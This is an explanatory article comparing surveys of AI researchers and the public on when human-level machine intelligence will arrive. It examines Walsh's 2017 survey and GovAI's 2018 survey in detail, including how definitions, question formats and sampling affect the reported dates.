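# When will human-level AI arrive? AI experts and the public compared

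## What do these surveys ask, and who counts as an expert?

Human-level AI generally means artificial intelligence that matches people across most kinds of work. Researchers have collected predictions of its arrival since at least 1972, when Donald Michie, a pioneer of AI in Britain, polled 67 British and American computer scientists. The most common answer was that it would take more than fifty years, according to Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

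Since 2017, several teams have asked both experts and the public about AI timelines. In the early comparisons, the public expected human-level AI decades sooner than experts did. Recent comparisons do not all agree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expects AI to succeed at eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, while the median member of the public doesn't expect this until 2037. The reversal could reflect a change in either group's views, in who answered, or in the question, since eight-hour software tasks are a much narrower target than human-level AI.

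### What has to happen

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, philosophers then at Oxford, surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013. They thought that phrases such as "human-level" and "artificial general intelligence" would put some respondents off or tie the questionnaire to one camp, so they coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they should perhaps have explained whether "most" meant most of the professions that exist or the professions in which most people work.

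*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) uses the same term, HLMI, but defines it much more strictly. The paper belongs to a series of surveys that AI Impacts, a research project under Katja Grace, has run since 2016. In this survey, HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The earlier definition only required machines to work in most professions as well as a typical human, and did not consider cost. Respondents set aside tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury. They also consider "feasibility, not adoption", so the machines only have to be possible to build, even if no firm has bought one.

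In both surveys, respondents assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Their dates for HLMI therefore do not reflect the chance that a large war, for example, sets research back for decades.

Grace and colleagues ask separately about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Again, only feasibility counts. The 2023 respondents put this date 69 years after the date for HLMI, although one would expect the two to be close because occupations consist of tasks.

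Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI with broad human-like competence, and its definitions vary the most. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI primarily as systems that can do "most economically valuable work at or above human level" across many domains. That threshold is closer to Müller and Bostrom's than to the one in the AI Impacts surveys. The report needs some care because language models did the primary drafting, under human direction and fact-checking, and because its summary says full automation of labour requires economic deployment. The survey rules out that reading by telling respondents to think of feasibility.

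Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, uses a four-part definition of AGI that includes general robotic abilities. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that this definition is too strict in some ways and too lenient in others. A system could do most remote office work but fail the robotics part, while another could meet all four parts but be unable to work through a long project or come up with a new scientific idea.

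Some researchers say human-level AI already exists when the definition is less demanding. In October 2026, the news outlet Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. The definition, as given in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian press report, does not mention cost or physical work. About 22% of the researchers said AGI already exists, and another 44% expected it within five years. The sample is too small to carry much weight, and the respondents had seen progress that those in earlier surveys had not. Their answers also aren't comparable with forecasts of when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, because that standard is much harder to meet.

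### Two ways of asking for a date

In a fixed-probability question, the respondent gets a probability and gives a year. Müller and Bostrom asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that HLMI would exist. Respondents picked a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked a box marked "never".

In a fixed-year question, respondents estimate the probability that HLMI will be feasible a given number of years from now, such as 20. Grace and colleagues gave half of their respondents only fixed-year questions, usually for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and the other half only fixed-probability questions.

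The fixed-year format, which asks how likely HLMI is by a given year, yields systematically later dates than asking for the year by which HLMI reaches a given probability. Someone who gives HLMI an even chance by 2045 should answer "50%" when asked about 2045 and "2045" when asked about 50%. The difference is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its subject. A comparison between experts and the public is therefore safest when both groups answered in the same format.

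Researchers usually summarise fixed-probability answers with the median. Müller and Bostrom's median for the 50% question was 2040, so half of the respondents who named a year chose an earlier one and half a later one. The median year was 2022 for a 10% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance, so the typical respondent was not confident that HLMI would arrive by 2040 and thought it might well come decades later. The mean for the 50% question was 2081. It was higher than the median because a few people picked years centuries away, which raises a mean but hardly changes a median, and nobody could pick a year before 2012. Müller and Bostrom excluded the seven respondents who ticked "never" for the 50% question from both the median and the mean.

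Grace and colleagues cannot take a plain median, because half of their respondents never named a year. They build an aggregate forecast, one probability curve that combines everybody's answers. Each respondent $i$ supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. To these the team fits a gamma distribution, a family of curves that suits waiting times because it starts at zero and can have a long tail. The result is a curve $F_i(t)$, the chance that this respondent gives to HLMI by year $t$. The aggregate is the average over all $n$ respondents,

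$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t),$$

and the headline date is the year in which $F(t)$ reaches 50%.

For example, suppose three people give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2035, 2050 and 2100 respectively. The median of those years is 2050 and the mean is 2062. If the same people give HLMI an 80%, 50% and 10% chance of arriving by 2050, the average is about 47%, so the aggregate forecast crosses 50% a little after 2050. With other answers, the aggregate and the median could be further apart.

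Sarma and colleagues and 80,000 Hours loosely call 2047, the headline date of the 2023 survey, a median, but it is the midpoint of an averaged curve. The band of uncertainty that Grace and colleagues draw around this curve is narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people took part. The researchers had not moved towards agreement, and some expected HLMI within a few years while others expected it in hundreds of years.

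### Who answers

Early polls of experts mostly surveyed whoever was at a conference. In 2006, at a meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that founded the field, participants voted on when machines would simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 votes, 41% were for "never" and 41% for more than 50 years. Five years later, 35 people at a conference in Oxford estimated the year by which human-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing, and their median answer was 2050. The two polls had different audiences and asked different questions, so nobody can now tell which difference affected the answers more.

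Müller and Bostrom tried to do better by writing to about 550 people in four groups:

- participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, mostly theorists and often critical of large claims
- attendees of two Oxford conferences on AGI in 2012, most of whom did technical work
- members of the Greek association for AI, which admits only published researchers
- the hundred most cited living authors in the field

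The survey received 170 responses. The response rate was 65% among the AGI attendees and 49% among the theorists, who knew the organisers, but 29% among the most cited authors and 10% in Greece. The AGI attendees gave earlier dates than the others and supplied 72 of the responses, so they strongly influence the overall median.

AI Impacts applies a more mechanical rule, counting anyone who has recently published at a leading AI venue as an expert. For its December 2024 survey, the team emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of five large conferences or in one journal. About 10% replied, leaving 1,580 respondents after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, reported these details in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

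AI Impacts selects experts by where they have published, a rule that others can check and repeat. Its weak points are the low response rate and the people it misses. Grace and colleagues found similar response rates across most groups in the 2023 wave. This is somewhat reassuring, but it cannot show whether people with strong views on the future of AI were more likely to respond. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws from. The mix of nationalities also matters, because in 2016, 2022 and 2023 researchers with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with a first degree from North America.

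Other surveys draw their experts from the elected fellows of professional societies, who tend to be senior, or from the staff of AI companies. 80,000 Hours compares several such groups and finds none of them especially reliable. Company leaders know the most about unreleased systems, but they also have money to raise and a reason to talk up their work. Published researchers understand the technology, but writing a good paper on one type of algorithm doesn't train them to forecast a whole field. Superforecasters, people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, have shown skill at predicting political and economic events in the near future. But many of them know little about AI, and their skill may not carry over to an unprecedented event decades ahead.

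Surveys of the public recruit people in different ways. For a random sample, the pollster draws names or addresses by lot, so every adult has a known chance of being invited. A weighted online panel starts with volunteers who sign up to take surveys, often for payment, and the pollster then weights their answers to match the population. If adults under 30 make up 20% of the country but only 10% of respondents, each of their answers counts double. Weighting corrects for traits the pollster has measured, such as age, sex and education, but not for an unmeasured interest in technology, and people with that interest may well have unusual views on AI.

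A convenience sample consists of people who were easy to reach or who chose to take part, such as website readers who clicked on a link. They may not resemble the population, and a larger sample does not correct this. Most expert surveys are not random samples either. Even the AI Impacts series, which uses complete lists of authors, depends on the one person in ten who replies.

### The dates AI researchers have given

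The table shows when AI researchers saw a 50% chance of HLMI.

| Survey | Answers collected | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170, from four groups | 2040 |
| AI Impacts | 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| AI Impacts | June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 2,778 (1,714 on HLMI) | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

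Müller and Bostrom asked about most professions and AI Impacts asked about every task, so the change from 2040 to 2061 at the top of the table doesn't show that researchers had grown more cautious. The AI Impacts rows are easier to compare with each other, because almost all of the 2023 questions are identical to those of 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The 2023 wave added four publication venues to the two used in 2022, but respondents from the new venues had similar opinions to the rest.

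The date by which researchers gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey of machine-learning researchers conducted in 2019, found a similar date, 2060. The date then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier in the next survey wave. It was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away at the end of 2024. Eight years of that 27-year drop are the time that passed between the surveys, and the other 19 are a change in what researchers expected.

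The 2042 figure comes from Portfolio's account of the survey. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* confirms the sample size but not the 2042 date. Portfolio also gives 2059 for the 2022 survey, where Grace and colleagues give 2060, so 2042 could be off by a year or so. The age of the answers matters more, because AI Impacts collected them 21 months before publishing the results in September 2026. The researchers had not yet seen any of the AI systems released in 2025 or 2026.

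## What did the 2017 survey of AI experts, robotics experts and non-experts find?

Between 20 January and 5 February 2017, Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, asked AI experts, robotics experts and non-experts the same question about HLMI. He published the results in *Expert and Non-expert Opinion About Technological Unemployment* (2018). The non-experts gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2039, more than twenty years earlier than the date either group of experts gave.

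Walsh's survey was mainly about jobs. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University had estimated that 47% of employment in the United States was at risk of automation within two decades. To reach this figure, they had a small group of economists and machine-learning researchers label 70 occupations by hand as at risk or not, then trained a program on those labels to classify 702 occupations. Of the occupations in the original 70 that the program classified as at risk, the group had labelled 94% the same way. But this only shows that the program agreed with the people who labelled its training data, and any mistakes in their labels would carry over to the other occupations. Walsh therefore asked much larger groups to classify the same 70 occupations.

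He also wanted to check Müller and Bostrom's date of 2040, because he suspected the many AGI researchers in their sample were predisposed to expect HLMI soon. Much AI research aims at narrower systems, such as programs that play Go or read mammograms, and he thought the people who build these would give later dates.

Walsh roughly compared his results with a March 2016 poll by Oren Etzioni, another AI researcher. Etzioni had asked 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when "superintelligence" would arrive, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose "never". Walsh drew little from this because superintelligence is a higher bar than HLMI and "more than 25 years" could mean 30 years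 or 300.

### Who took part

The first group was 200 authors from two selective AI conferences, one in 2011 and one in 2015. The second was 101 robotics experts, either authors from a leading 2016 robotics conference or fellows of the main professional society for engineers who work in robotics. Walsh (2017) writes in an earlier version of the paper that he sent questionnaires to the robotics group until at least 100 people had replied. He gives no response rate for either group.

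Walsh recruited the non-experts through an article he wrote for The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. The article was about Libratus, a Carnegie Mellon University program that was about to beat four of the world's top poker players. Walsh received 548 responses.

Walsh describes the readers of The Conversation as educated, young and relatively affluent. He reports that 85% had at least an undergraduate degree, 40% had an annual income of $100,000 or more, and 59% were under 44. About 36% lived in Australia and 29% in the United States. AI Impacts' summary, *Walsh 2017 survey*, presents these as figures for the respondents. They more likely describe the website's whole audience, because none of the eight questions in Walsh's survey asked about age, education or income. The website's annual reader survey does ask about all three, as Zardo, Barnett and colleagues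 (2018) explain in *Does engagement predict research use?*. The Conversation (2015) reported that 83% of readers in the 2015 edition had a degree and 52% had an income of $100,000 or more.

The people who took Walsh's survey could therefore have been more or less educated than his figures suggest. Some may not have been regular readers of the website, since it lets other sites republish its articles for free. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, republished the poker article on its blog, including the survey invitation.

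Walsh also did not check whether any of the readers worked in AI. He assumed that most did not, which seems reasonable. If a few were experts and answered as the other experts did, they would have made the gap between experts and non-experts look slightly smaller than it was.

### The questionnaire

The first seven questions each listed ten occupations, and respondents said whether each one was likely to be automated in the next two decades. A link beside each occupation led to a description of the work and the skills it required.

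Walsh arranged the occupations so that the easiest cases came first. The first question contained the five occupations that Frey and Osborne's program had rated most at risk and the five it had rated least at risk. The second contained the next five from each end, and so on, until the seventh question reached the occupations in the middle. Each question listed its ten occupations in random order. Walsh hoped that an easy start would keep people from giving up and prepare them for the harder cases.

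In the eighth and last question, Walsh asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. He used Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI, which covers most professions, not every task. Respondents chose from 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never".

### When the three groups expected HLMI

The table shows the median answer of each group.

| Chance of HLMI | AI experts | Robotics experts | Non-experts |
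|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2035 | 2033 | 2026 |
| 50% | 2061 | 2065 | 2039 |
| 90% | 2109 | 2118 | 2060 |

The non-experts gave earlier dates than the experts at every level of probability, by seven to nine years at 10%, 22 to 26 years at 50%, and about half a century at 90%. Counting from 2017, the AI experts expected to wait about twice as long as the non-experts at each level (18, 44 and 92 years, compared with 9, 22 and 43).

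The two expert groups' forecasts differed by only two to nine years. Walsh recruited the groups from separate fields, so their later dates are unlikely to be peculiar to one research community.

Most of the years in the table were not on the list of options. Walsh estimated them by interpolation, which means drawing a straight line between the two nearest dates. Let $a$ and $b$ be neighbouring dates on the list, and let $F(a)$ be the share of a group that chose $a$ or something earlier. If fewer than half of the group had chosen a date by $a$ but at least half had by $b$, the median is

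$$m = a + (b - a)\,\frac{0.5 - F(a)}{F(b) - F(a)}.$$

For example, suppose 40% of a group chose 2050 or earlier and 65% chose 2075 or earlier. The median then lies two-fifths of the way from 2050 to 2075, at 2060.

The median AI expert therefore ticked 2075 for the 50% question, and the median non-expert ticked 2040. The interpolation treats a tick at 2075 as a belief that HLMI will reach that probability between 2050 and 2075. Respondents may instead have ticked the date closest to their own estimate, so that someone thinking of 2060 would have ticked 2050. On that reading, the medians are about 2073 for AI experts and 2044 for non-experts, and the gap is close to 30 years instead of 22. The non-experts' median is earlier on both readings, but the size of the gap is less certain than the exact years suggest.

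The experts' dates for a 90% chance are much less reliable, because calculating them requires an end date for the answer "after 2100", which has none. Walsh must have chosen one, but he doesn't say which. If he used 2125, for instance, the AI experts' 2109 lies 36% of the way from 2100 to 2125. If he had used 2200, the same answers would have produced 2136 for the AI experts and 2172 for the robotics experts. Whatever date he chose, at least half of each expert group ticked "after 2100" or "never", while at least half of the non-experts ticked 2075 or earlier.

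### Which jobs they thought were at risk

The non-experts also thought that more occupations would be automated within two decades.

| Group | Respondents | Mean number at risk, out of 70 | Median | 95% confidence interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 200 | 31.1 | 33 | 29.6 to 32.6 |
| Robotics experts | 101 | 29.0 | 29 | 27.0 to 31.0 |
| Non-experts | 473 | 36.5 | 37 | 35.6 to 37.5 |

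Walsh compared the means with t-tests, which calculate the probability that a difference at least as large as the one observed would appear by chance if the two populations had the same mean. That probability was below 0.01% when the non-experts were compared with either group of experts. It was 9.6% when the AI experts were compared with the robotics experts, above the usual 5% cut-off, so the survey gives no firm evidence that those two groups disagreed.

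The groups' answers overlapped considerably, even though the differences were statistically significant. The non-experts' mean was only 5.4 occupations higher than the AI experts', while the standard deviation within each group was 10 to 11 occupations. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, about three in ten AI experts marked more occupations than the average non-expert did. Even the robotics experts, the most cautious group, thought that 41% of the occupations were at risk.

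The groups disagreed most about professional work.

| Occupation | Experts who expected automation within two decades | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Economist | 12% | 39% |
| Electrical engineer | 6% | 33% |
| Technical writer | 31% | 54% |
| Civil engineer | 6% | 30% |

The gaps were around 20 percentage points for law clerks, lawyers, market research analysts, marketing specialists, physicians and surgeons. Walsh agreed with the experts on the four occupations in the table. He argued that only a few parts of an electrical engineer's job, such as technical drawing, were likely to be automated in that time, and that computers could write short news reports but were far from being able to write long technical documents. He also cited official American projections that employment would grow in all four occupations over the next decade. These projections are weaker support because they also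 rest on assumptions about technology.

These differences may reflect knowledge of the jobs as well as knowledge of AI. Many AI and robotics researchers have trained or worked with engineers, so they probably know better than most people what an engineer does. Someone who thinks the job is mostly calculation will expect a computer to take it over sooner. Uncertainty could also have contributed, since a person guessing at random would mark about half of the occupations, and the non-experts marked 52%.

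Respondents who expected HLMI sooner tended to consider more occupations at risk. Walsh plotted the average number of occupations considered at risk against the year respondents gave for a 50% chance of HLMI, and found a clear downward trend.

This suggests that respondents had a fairly coherent view of how fast machines would improve, rather than picking dates at random. It's weaker evidence about why the groups differed. Walsh shows a single trend for all respondents, and some of it would appear even if the two answers were unrelated within each group, because the non-experts tended to give both earlier dates and higher counts. The order of the questions may also have strengthened the trend. Respondents judged 70 occupations before they reached the question about HLMI, and someone who had just marked 50 as at risk might have felt that a distant date for HLMI would be inconsistent.

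### How much of the gap comes from the design

The readers differed from the experts in how they came to the survey as well as in expertise. They had chosen to open an article about AI, read as far as the invitation and then worked through a list of 70 occupations. Each step probably filtered out people with little interest in the subject. Walsh describes them as non-experts "interested in the future of AI", but his graphs label them "Public", and his conclusions are about what the public expects and fears. A convenience sample can't support those conclusions. The t-tests don't correct the problem, because they account for chance in random sampling but not for people selecting themselves.

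The article may also have affected the answers. Before reaching the survey, readers learned that computers had beaten people at backgammon, chess and Go. They also read that AI was starting to take over in narrow fields, such as reading mammograms and transcribing Chinese, and that the list was growing "almost weekly". Walsh then asked whether computers would eventually take all the jobs and cited an estimate that 47% of American jobs were at risk. Just below the invitation to the survey, he named taxi drivers, truck drivers and radiographers as already under threat.

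Walsh included some counterpoints in the article. He wrote that Libratus could only play against a single opponent and that it would be a few years before computers could play well against four or more. He also mentioned limitations of the Oxford study and said that technology would create new jobs too. Still, most of what readers saw was about machines overtaking people, which seems more likely to have made their predicted dates earlier than later. Walsh doesn't report showing the article to the experts. He could have measured its influence by surveying some readers before they read it and others after. Without such a test, nobody knows how many of the 22 years it accounts for.

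The results for occupations show how hard it is to separate these influences. The non-experts' median of 37 occupations matches the number that Frey and Osborne's group had labelled as at risk. Non-experts who had just seen the 47% estimate may have used it as a guide to how many jobs to mark. However, they did not always agree with the group about individual jobs. For example, the group had labelled economists as safe, and 39% of the non-experts disagreed. The experts may also have known the estimate, since the press had covered it widely.

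It is also unclear how many readers the results describe. Walsh reports 548 responses, but his table of occupation results includes only 473 non-experts, and AI Impacts could find no explanation for the difference. Perhaps the other 75 people gave up partway through. If so, the HLMI question would have had the fewest answers because it came last, and the readers who reached it would have been the most persistent. Walsh doesn't say how many people answered that question or give a margin of error for the HLMI dates.

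The choice of experts matters about as much as the difference between experts and non-experts. Walsh's AI experts gave a 50% date 21 years later than Müller and Bostrom's respondents did, and 22 years later than his own non-experts did. The non-experts' 50% date was 2039, only a year before the 2040 of Müller and Bostrom's respondents. The non-experts' 10% date was four years later than that sample's, and their 90% date was 15 years earlier.

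Walsh had predicted that experts outside AGI research would give later dates, and they did, as had the other groups in Müller and Bostrom's survey. But the two surveys were also about four years apart and offered different answer options, so differences in who was surveyed may not explain the whole 21-year gap.

His AI experts do look typical of published researchers at the time. The researchers in AI Impacts' 2016 survey also gave 2061, although one would expect its stricter definition of HLMI to produce a later date. The match is partly luck, since the two surveys calculated their dates differently, but it makes it less likely that his AI experts were unusually cautious. The doubts about the gap therefore mainly concern the non-experts.

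### Walsh's explanation and advice

Walsh attributes the experts' caution about jobs to their later dates for HLMI. Someone who thinks machines are forty years from matching people at most professions will not expect them to take over most occupations in twenty. This is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the experts chose later dates.

Walsh's explanation is that the public underestimates the many technical obstacles that remain. He names three areas in which robotics and AI still struggled, which were handling physical objects, common-sense reasoning and understanding natural language. AI has since progressed rapidly in the last of these. Specialists deal with such problems every day, while other people mostly hear about AI when it succeeds, as the readers of the poker article just had. The explanation is plausible, but Walsh did not test it. He did not ask respondents to explain their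 dates or say which obstacles they had in mind, and the same results could have come from the way he recruited the readers.

Walsh concludes from the gap that, if the experts are right, society may have more time to prepare for the automation of jobs than the public fears. He stresses, however, that even the experts expected a large share of occupations to be at risk within two decades. He recommends using the technology to augment workers instead of replacing them where possible.

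Walsh also thinks that public expectations about the speed of progress "may need to be dampened", and that researchers should do more to explain the obstacles, partly because he wants to avoid another AI winter. In past AI winters, funding for AI research collapsed when progress fell short of what the public had been led to expect.

This advice assumes that the experts' dates were more accurate. His survey could not establish that, because it measured how far apart the groups were, not which was closer to the truth. If the non-experts turned out to be closer, dampening their expectations would have left people with less time to prepare than they expected.

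## What did GovAI's 2018 survey of the American public find?

In June 2018, the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group at the University of Oxford, asked 2,000 American adults a question similar to Walsh's. The polling firm YouGov had selected them to resemble the whole country, whereas Walsh's non-experts had chosen to read an article about AI before they answered his questions. GovAI's respondents expected HLMI even sooner than Walsh's readers had. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that the median respondent gave it a 54% chance of existing by 2028.

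Baobao Zhang was then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Allan Dafoe was GovAI's director. Both had worked on *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which reported the 2016 AI Impacts survey of researchers. They used that survey's results as their main comparison.

### The sample and the question

YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and kept 2,000 who matched a model of the adult population by gender, age, race and education, according to GovAI's *Appendix A*. It built the model from the American Community Survey, a large government survey. It then weighted the answers to match the country on other traits, including 2016 presidential vote. YouGov draws on a panel of volunteers, so the sample was not random, but it represented the public much better than Walsh's self-selected readers did. Zhang and Dafoe also registered their analysis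 plan in advance, which made it harder to pick the calculation that gave the most striking result.

However, the respondents read about AI during the survey. Zhang and Dafoe told all of them that leading analysts saw an "AI arms race" beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars. About half also read a warning about AI from Elon Musk or the physicist Stephen Hawking. If respondents saw the questions in the questionnaire's order, they read all this before reaching the questions about HLMI. None of it was about dates, but it may have made rapid progress seem more likely.

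The survey defined HLMI as machines that can do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today" better than the median human at each task. It gave the example of asking subtle common-sense questions like those travel agents ask. Respondents set aside tasks that law or custom reserves for people, such as serving on a jury.

Respondents then estimated the chance that HLMI would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years, a fixed-year question that didn't ask them to name a date. The instructions mention a slider, but the published answers fall into seven bands, from "very unlikely" (less than 5%) to "very likely" (more than 95%), with "I don't know" as an eighth option. In the analysis, each band counts as its midpoint, so an answer of 60–80% becomes 70%.

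### How soon the public expected HLMI

The table shows the results from *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of GovAI's report. A quarter of respondents gave a probability at or below the lower quartile, and a quarter gave one at or above the upper quartile.

| HLMI exists by | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 30% | 54% | 70% |
| 2038 | 50% | 70% | 88% |
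| 2068 | 70% | 88% | 97% |

Respondents disagreed widely about the chance of HLMI by 2028. About 13% put it below 20%, while 7% put it above 95%. They were much surer about the longer term, and 41% put the chance of HLMI by 2068 above 95%.

The headline figure of 54% for 2028 isn't the midpoint of any of the seven answer bands. About 13% of the sample answered "I don't know" for that year, and Zhang and Dafoe replaced each of those answers with the average of all the others, which was 54%. When the 2,000 respondents are ranked by answer, the first 48% chose 50% or less and the next 13% are those who didn't know, so the median falls among them. Without them, the median respondent chose the 40–60% band, which counts as 50%. The extra four points therefore come from the substitution, and the public saw HLMI by 2028 as about as likely as not. The medians for 2038 and 2068 are the same with or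 without the people who didn't know, apart from rounding.

The average answer of 54% for HLMI may suggest a firmer view than many people had. At the start of the survey, each respondent judged how likely five out of 15 global risks were to happen within ten years. The average answers all fell between 45% and 69%, with the use of weapons of mass destruction, for example, at 49%. The HLMI average is close to most of these, and some respondents probably picked a number near the middle because they had no real opinion. Some also hurried through the survey, and they were less likely to give obvious answers elsewhere, such as ticking robots when the question was about robotics.

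But the answers were not all guesswork. The probabilities people gave were higher for later years, as they should be, and a person with no opinion has little reason to choose "more than 95%" for 2068.

To compare the public with researchers, Zhang and Dafoe combined the individual answers into an aggregate forecast, using the same method as the 2016 survey. The public's forecast reaches 50% in 2026, while the researchers' forecast reached it in 2061. Zhang and Dafoe did not ask about any year before 2028, so the 2026 date depends on the shape of the fitted curve, and the answers support nothing more precise than "within about ten years".

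The gap is even wider when Americans are compared with researchers from North America. Grace and colleagues reported that in 2016, researchers with a first degree from North America gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 74 years, or by about 2090, while those with a first degree from Asia gave it a 50% chance within 30 years. The 2061 date averages over groups whose forecasts were 44 years apart.

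### Did the public get an easier question?

The main objection to this comparison is that the two groups were forecasting different things. For the researchers, HLMI meant that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The public was asked about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human, at any cost. That is an easier target, so people could expect it sooner without disagreeing with the researchers.

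Zhang accepted that this might explain some of the difference. In Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a podcast interview, she said the researchers' definition had set a higher bar. She still thought the difference was "quite large", and it had surprised her.

GovAI gives two replies to the objection. The first is that the gap is too large for the definitions to explain. GovAI did not test this judgement, and the 2016 survey gives a reason to doubt it. Grace and colleagues asked some of their researchers about full automation of labour instead of HLMI. They considered the two questions logically similar, yet the 50% date was 122 years away for full automation and 45 years away for HLMI. The change of wording moved the date by 77 years, more than twice the gap between the researchers and the public, so the size of a gap can't rule out wording as the cause.

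The second reply is a pilot survey from July 2017 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. Respondents gave a median probability of 44% by 2027, 62% by 2037 and 83% by 2067. GovAI describes this as a similar result "using the definition in Grace et al.", and Zhang repeated in the interview that the pilot had used that definition.

The wording GovAI quotes from the pilot does not match that description. It defines human-level AI as computer systems with "the intelligence of an average human being", which can complete tasks or make decisions "as successfully as the average human can". It does not require machines to do every task, to cost less than people, or even to outperform them. It resembles Müller and Bostrom's "typical human" definition, which Grace and colleagues describe as less demanding than their own.

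GovAI may have quoted the wrong text. If the quotation is right, the pilot doesn't resolve the objection, because it again gave the public an easy definition instead of the researchers' hard one. It does show that the early dates weren't limited to one sample or wording. A straight line between the pilot's first two medians reaches 50% in about 2030, three decades before the researchers' date.

### Researchers with a similar definition

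Zhang had said in the interview that her team planned to ask AI researchers again, hoping for more comparable results. The new survey, *Forecasting AI Progress*, provided a better answer later in 2019. In it, 289 researchers forecast HLMI under a definition close to the one in the public survey. The table gives the wording of all four surveys.

| Survey | Which tasks | Standard for machines | Must machines be cheaper? |
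|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, 2016 | "every task" | better than "human workers" | Yes |
| Public pilot, 2017 | "tasks" and "decisions", without saying how many | as good as "the average human" | No |
| Public, 2018 | "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today" | better than "the median human (today)" | No |
| Researchers, 2019 | "almost all" economically relevant tasks, meaning more than 90% of them | better than "the median human paid to do that task" | No |

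The last two definitions are similar, but the words "paid to do that task" make the researchers' definition, read literally, harder to meet for every skilled job. The median human has never performed an operation, so a machine could beat that person at surgery and still be a terrible surgeon, whereas the median person paid to operate is a working surgeon. Many members of the public may have pictured a competent worker anyway, since it would be odd to compare a machine with someone who has never done the job.

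The researchers also had a clearer definition of which tasks counted. Their question referred them to O\*NET, an American database of the tasks that each occupation requires, and defined "almost all" as more than 90%. The public had only the example of travel agents, which may have drawn attention to conversation and away from plumbing or nursing. But the 90% threshold could also have given an easier target to researchers who would otherwise have read "almost all" as 99% of tasks.

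With this definition, the researchers' aggregate forecast reached 50% in 2060, 34 years after the public's date of 2026. Matching the definitions more closely therefore only slightly narrowed the gap. The two groups' forecasts differ most in the near term.

| Time ahead | Public, 2018 | Researchers, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 years | 54% by 2028 | 5% by 2030 |
| About 20 years | 70% by 2038 | 18% by 2040 |
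| About 50 years | 88% by 2068 | 63% by 2070 |

The public's figures are medians of individual answers and the researchers' come from an aggregate curve, so differences of a few points mean little, but a difference of about 50 points, as in the first two rows, is meaningful. The researchers' curve does not reach 54% until about 2063.

Two other differences in method are unlikely to have created the gap. The 2019 survey used a new averaging method, but the older method gave nearly the same 50% date. Everyone in the public survey answered fixed-year questions, while some researchers answered fixed-probability ones. Researchers give later dates in the fixed-year format, so asking them all fixed-year questions would probably have widened the gap.

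The 2019 survey also gives a rough idea of how much the definition matters to researchers' forecasts. The team re-surveyed participants from 2016 using the original, stricter definition. The 49 whose answers could be matched gave a 50% date of 2076, 16 years later than the 2060 given by researchers who saw the easier definition. However, participants were not randomly assigned to the definitions, and the 49 were a small group whose 2016 dates had already been slightly later than average. Even if the definition accounted for all 16 years, the smaller difference between "the median human" and "the median human paid to do that task" would have to shift the date by about twice as many years to explain the remaining 34-year gap.

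On this evidence, the easier definition probably explains at most a small part of the gap, although the odd result for full automation is a reason not to rule out a larger effect. Only a survey that gives both groups the same wording could settle the question.

### Respondents with technical degrees

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Zhang tentatively suggested that the public might have a different idea of what AI is than experts do, or might not understand what AI research and development involves. The second explanation is similar to Walsh's suggestion that people underestimate the technical obstacles.

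If that were the main reason, people with technical training should give later dates than everyone else. But the forecasts of the 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering were only a little lower.

| HLMI exists by | Median, with degree | Median, without | Mean, with degree | Mean, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 50% | 54% | 48% | 55% |
| 2038 | 70% | 70% | 67% | 71% |
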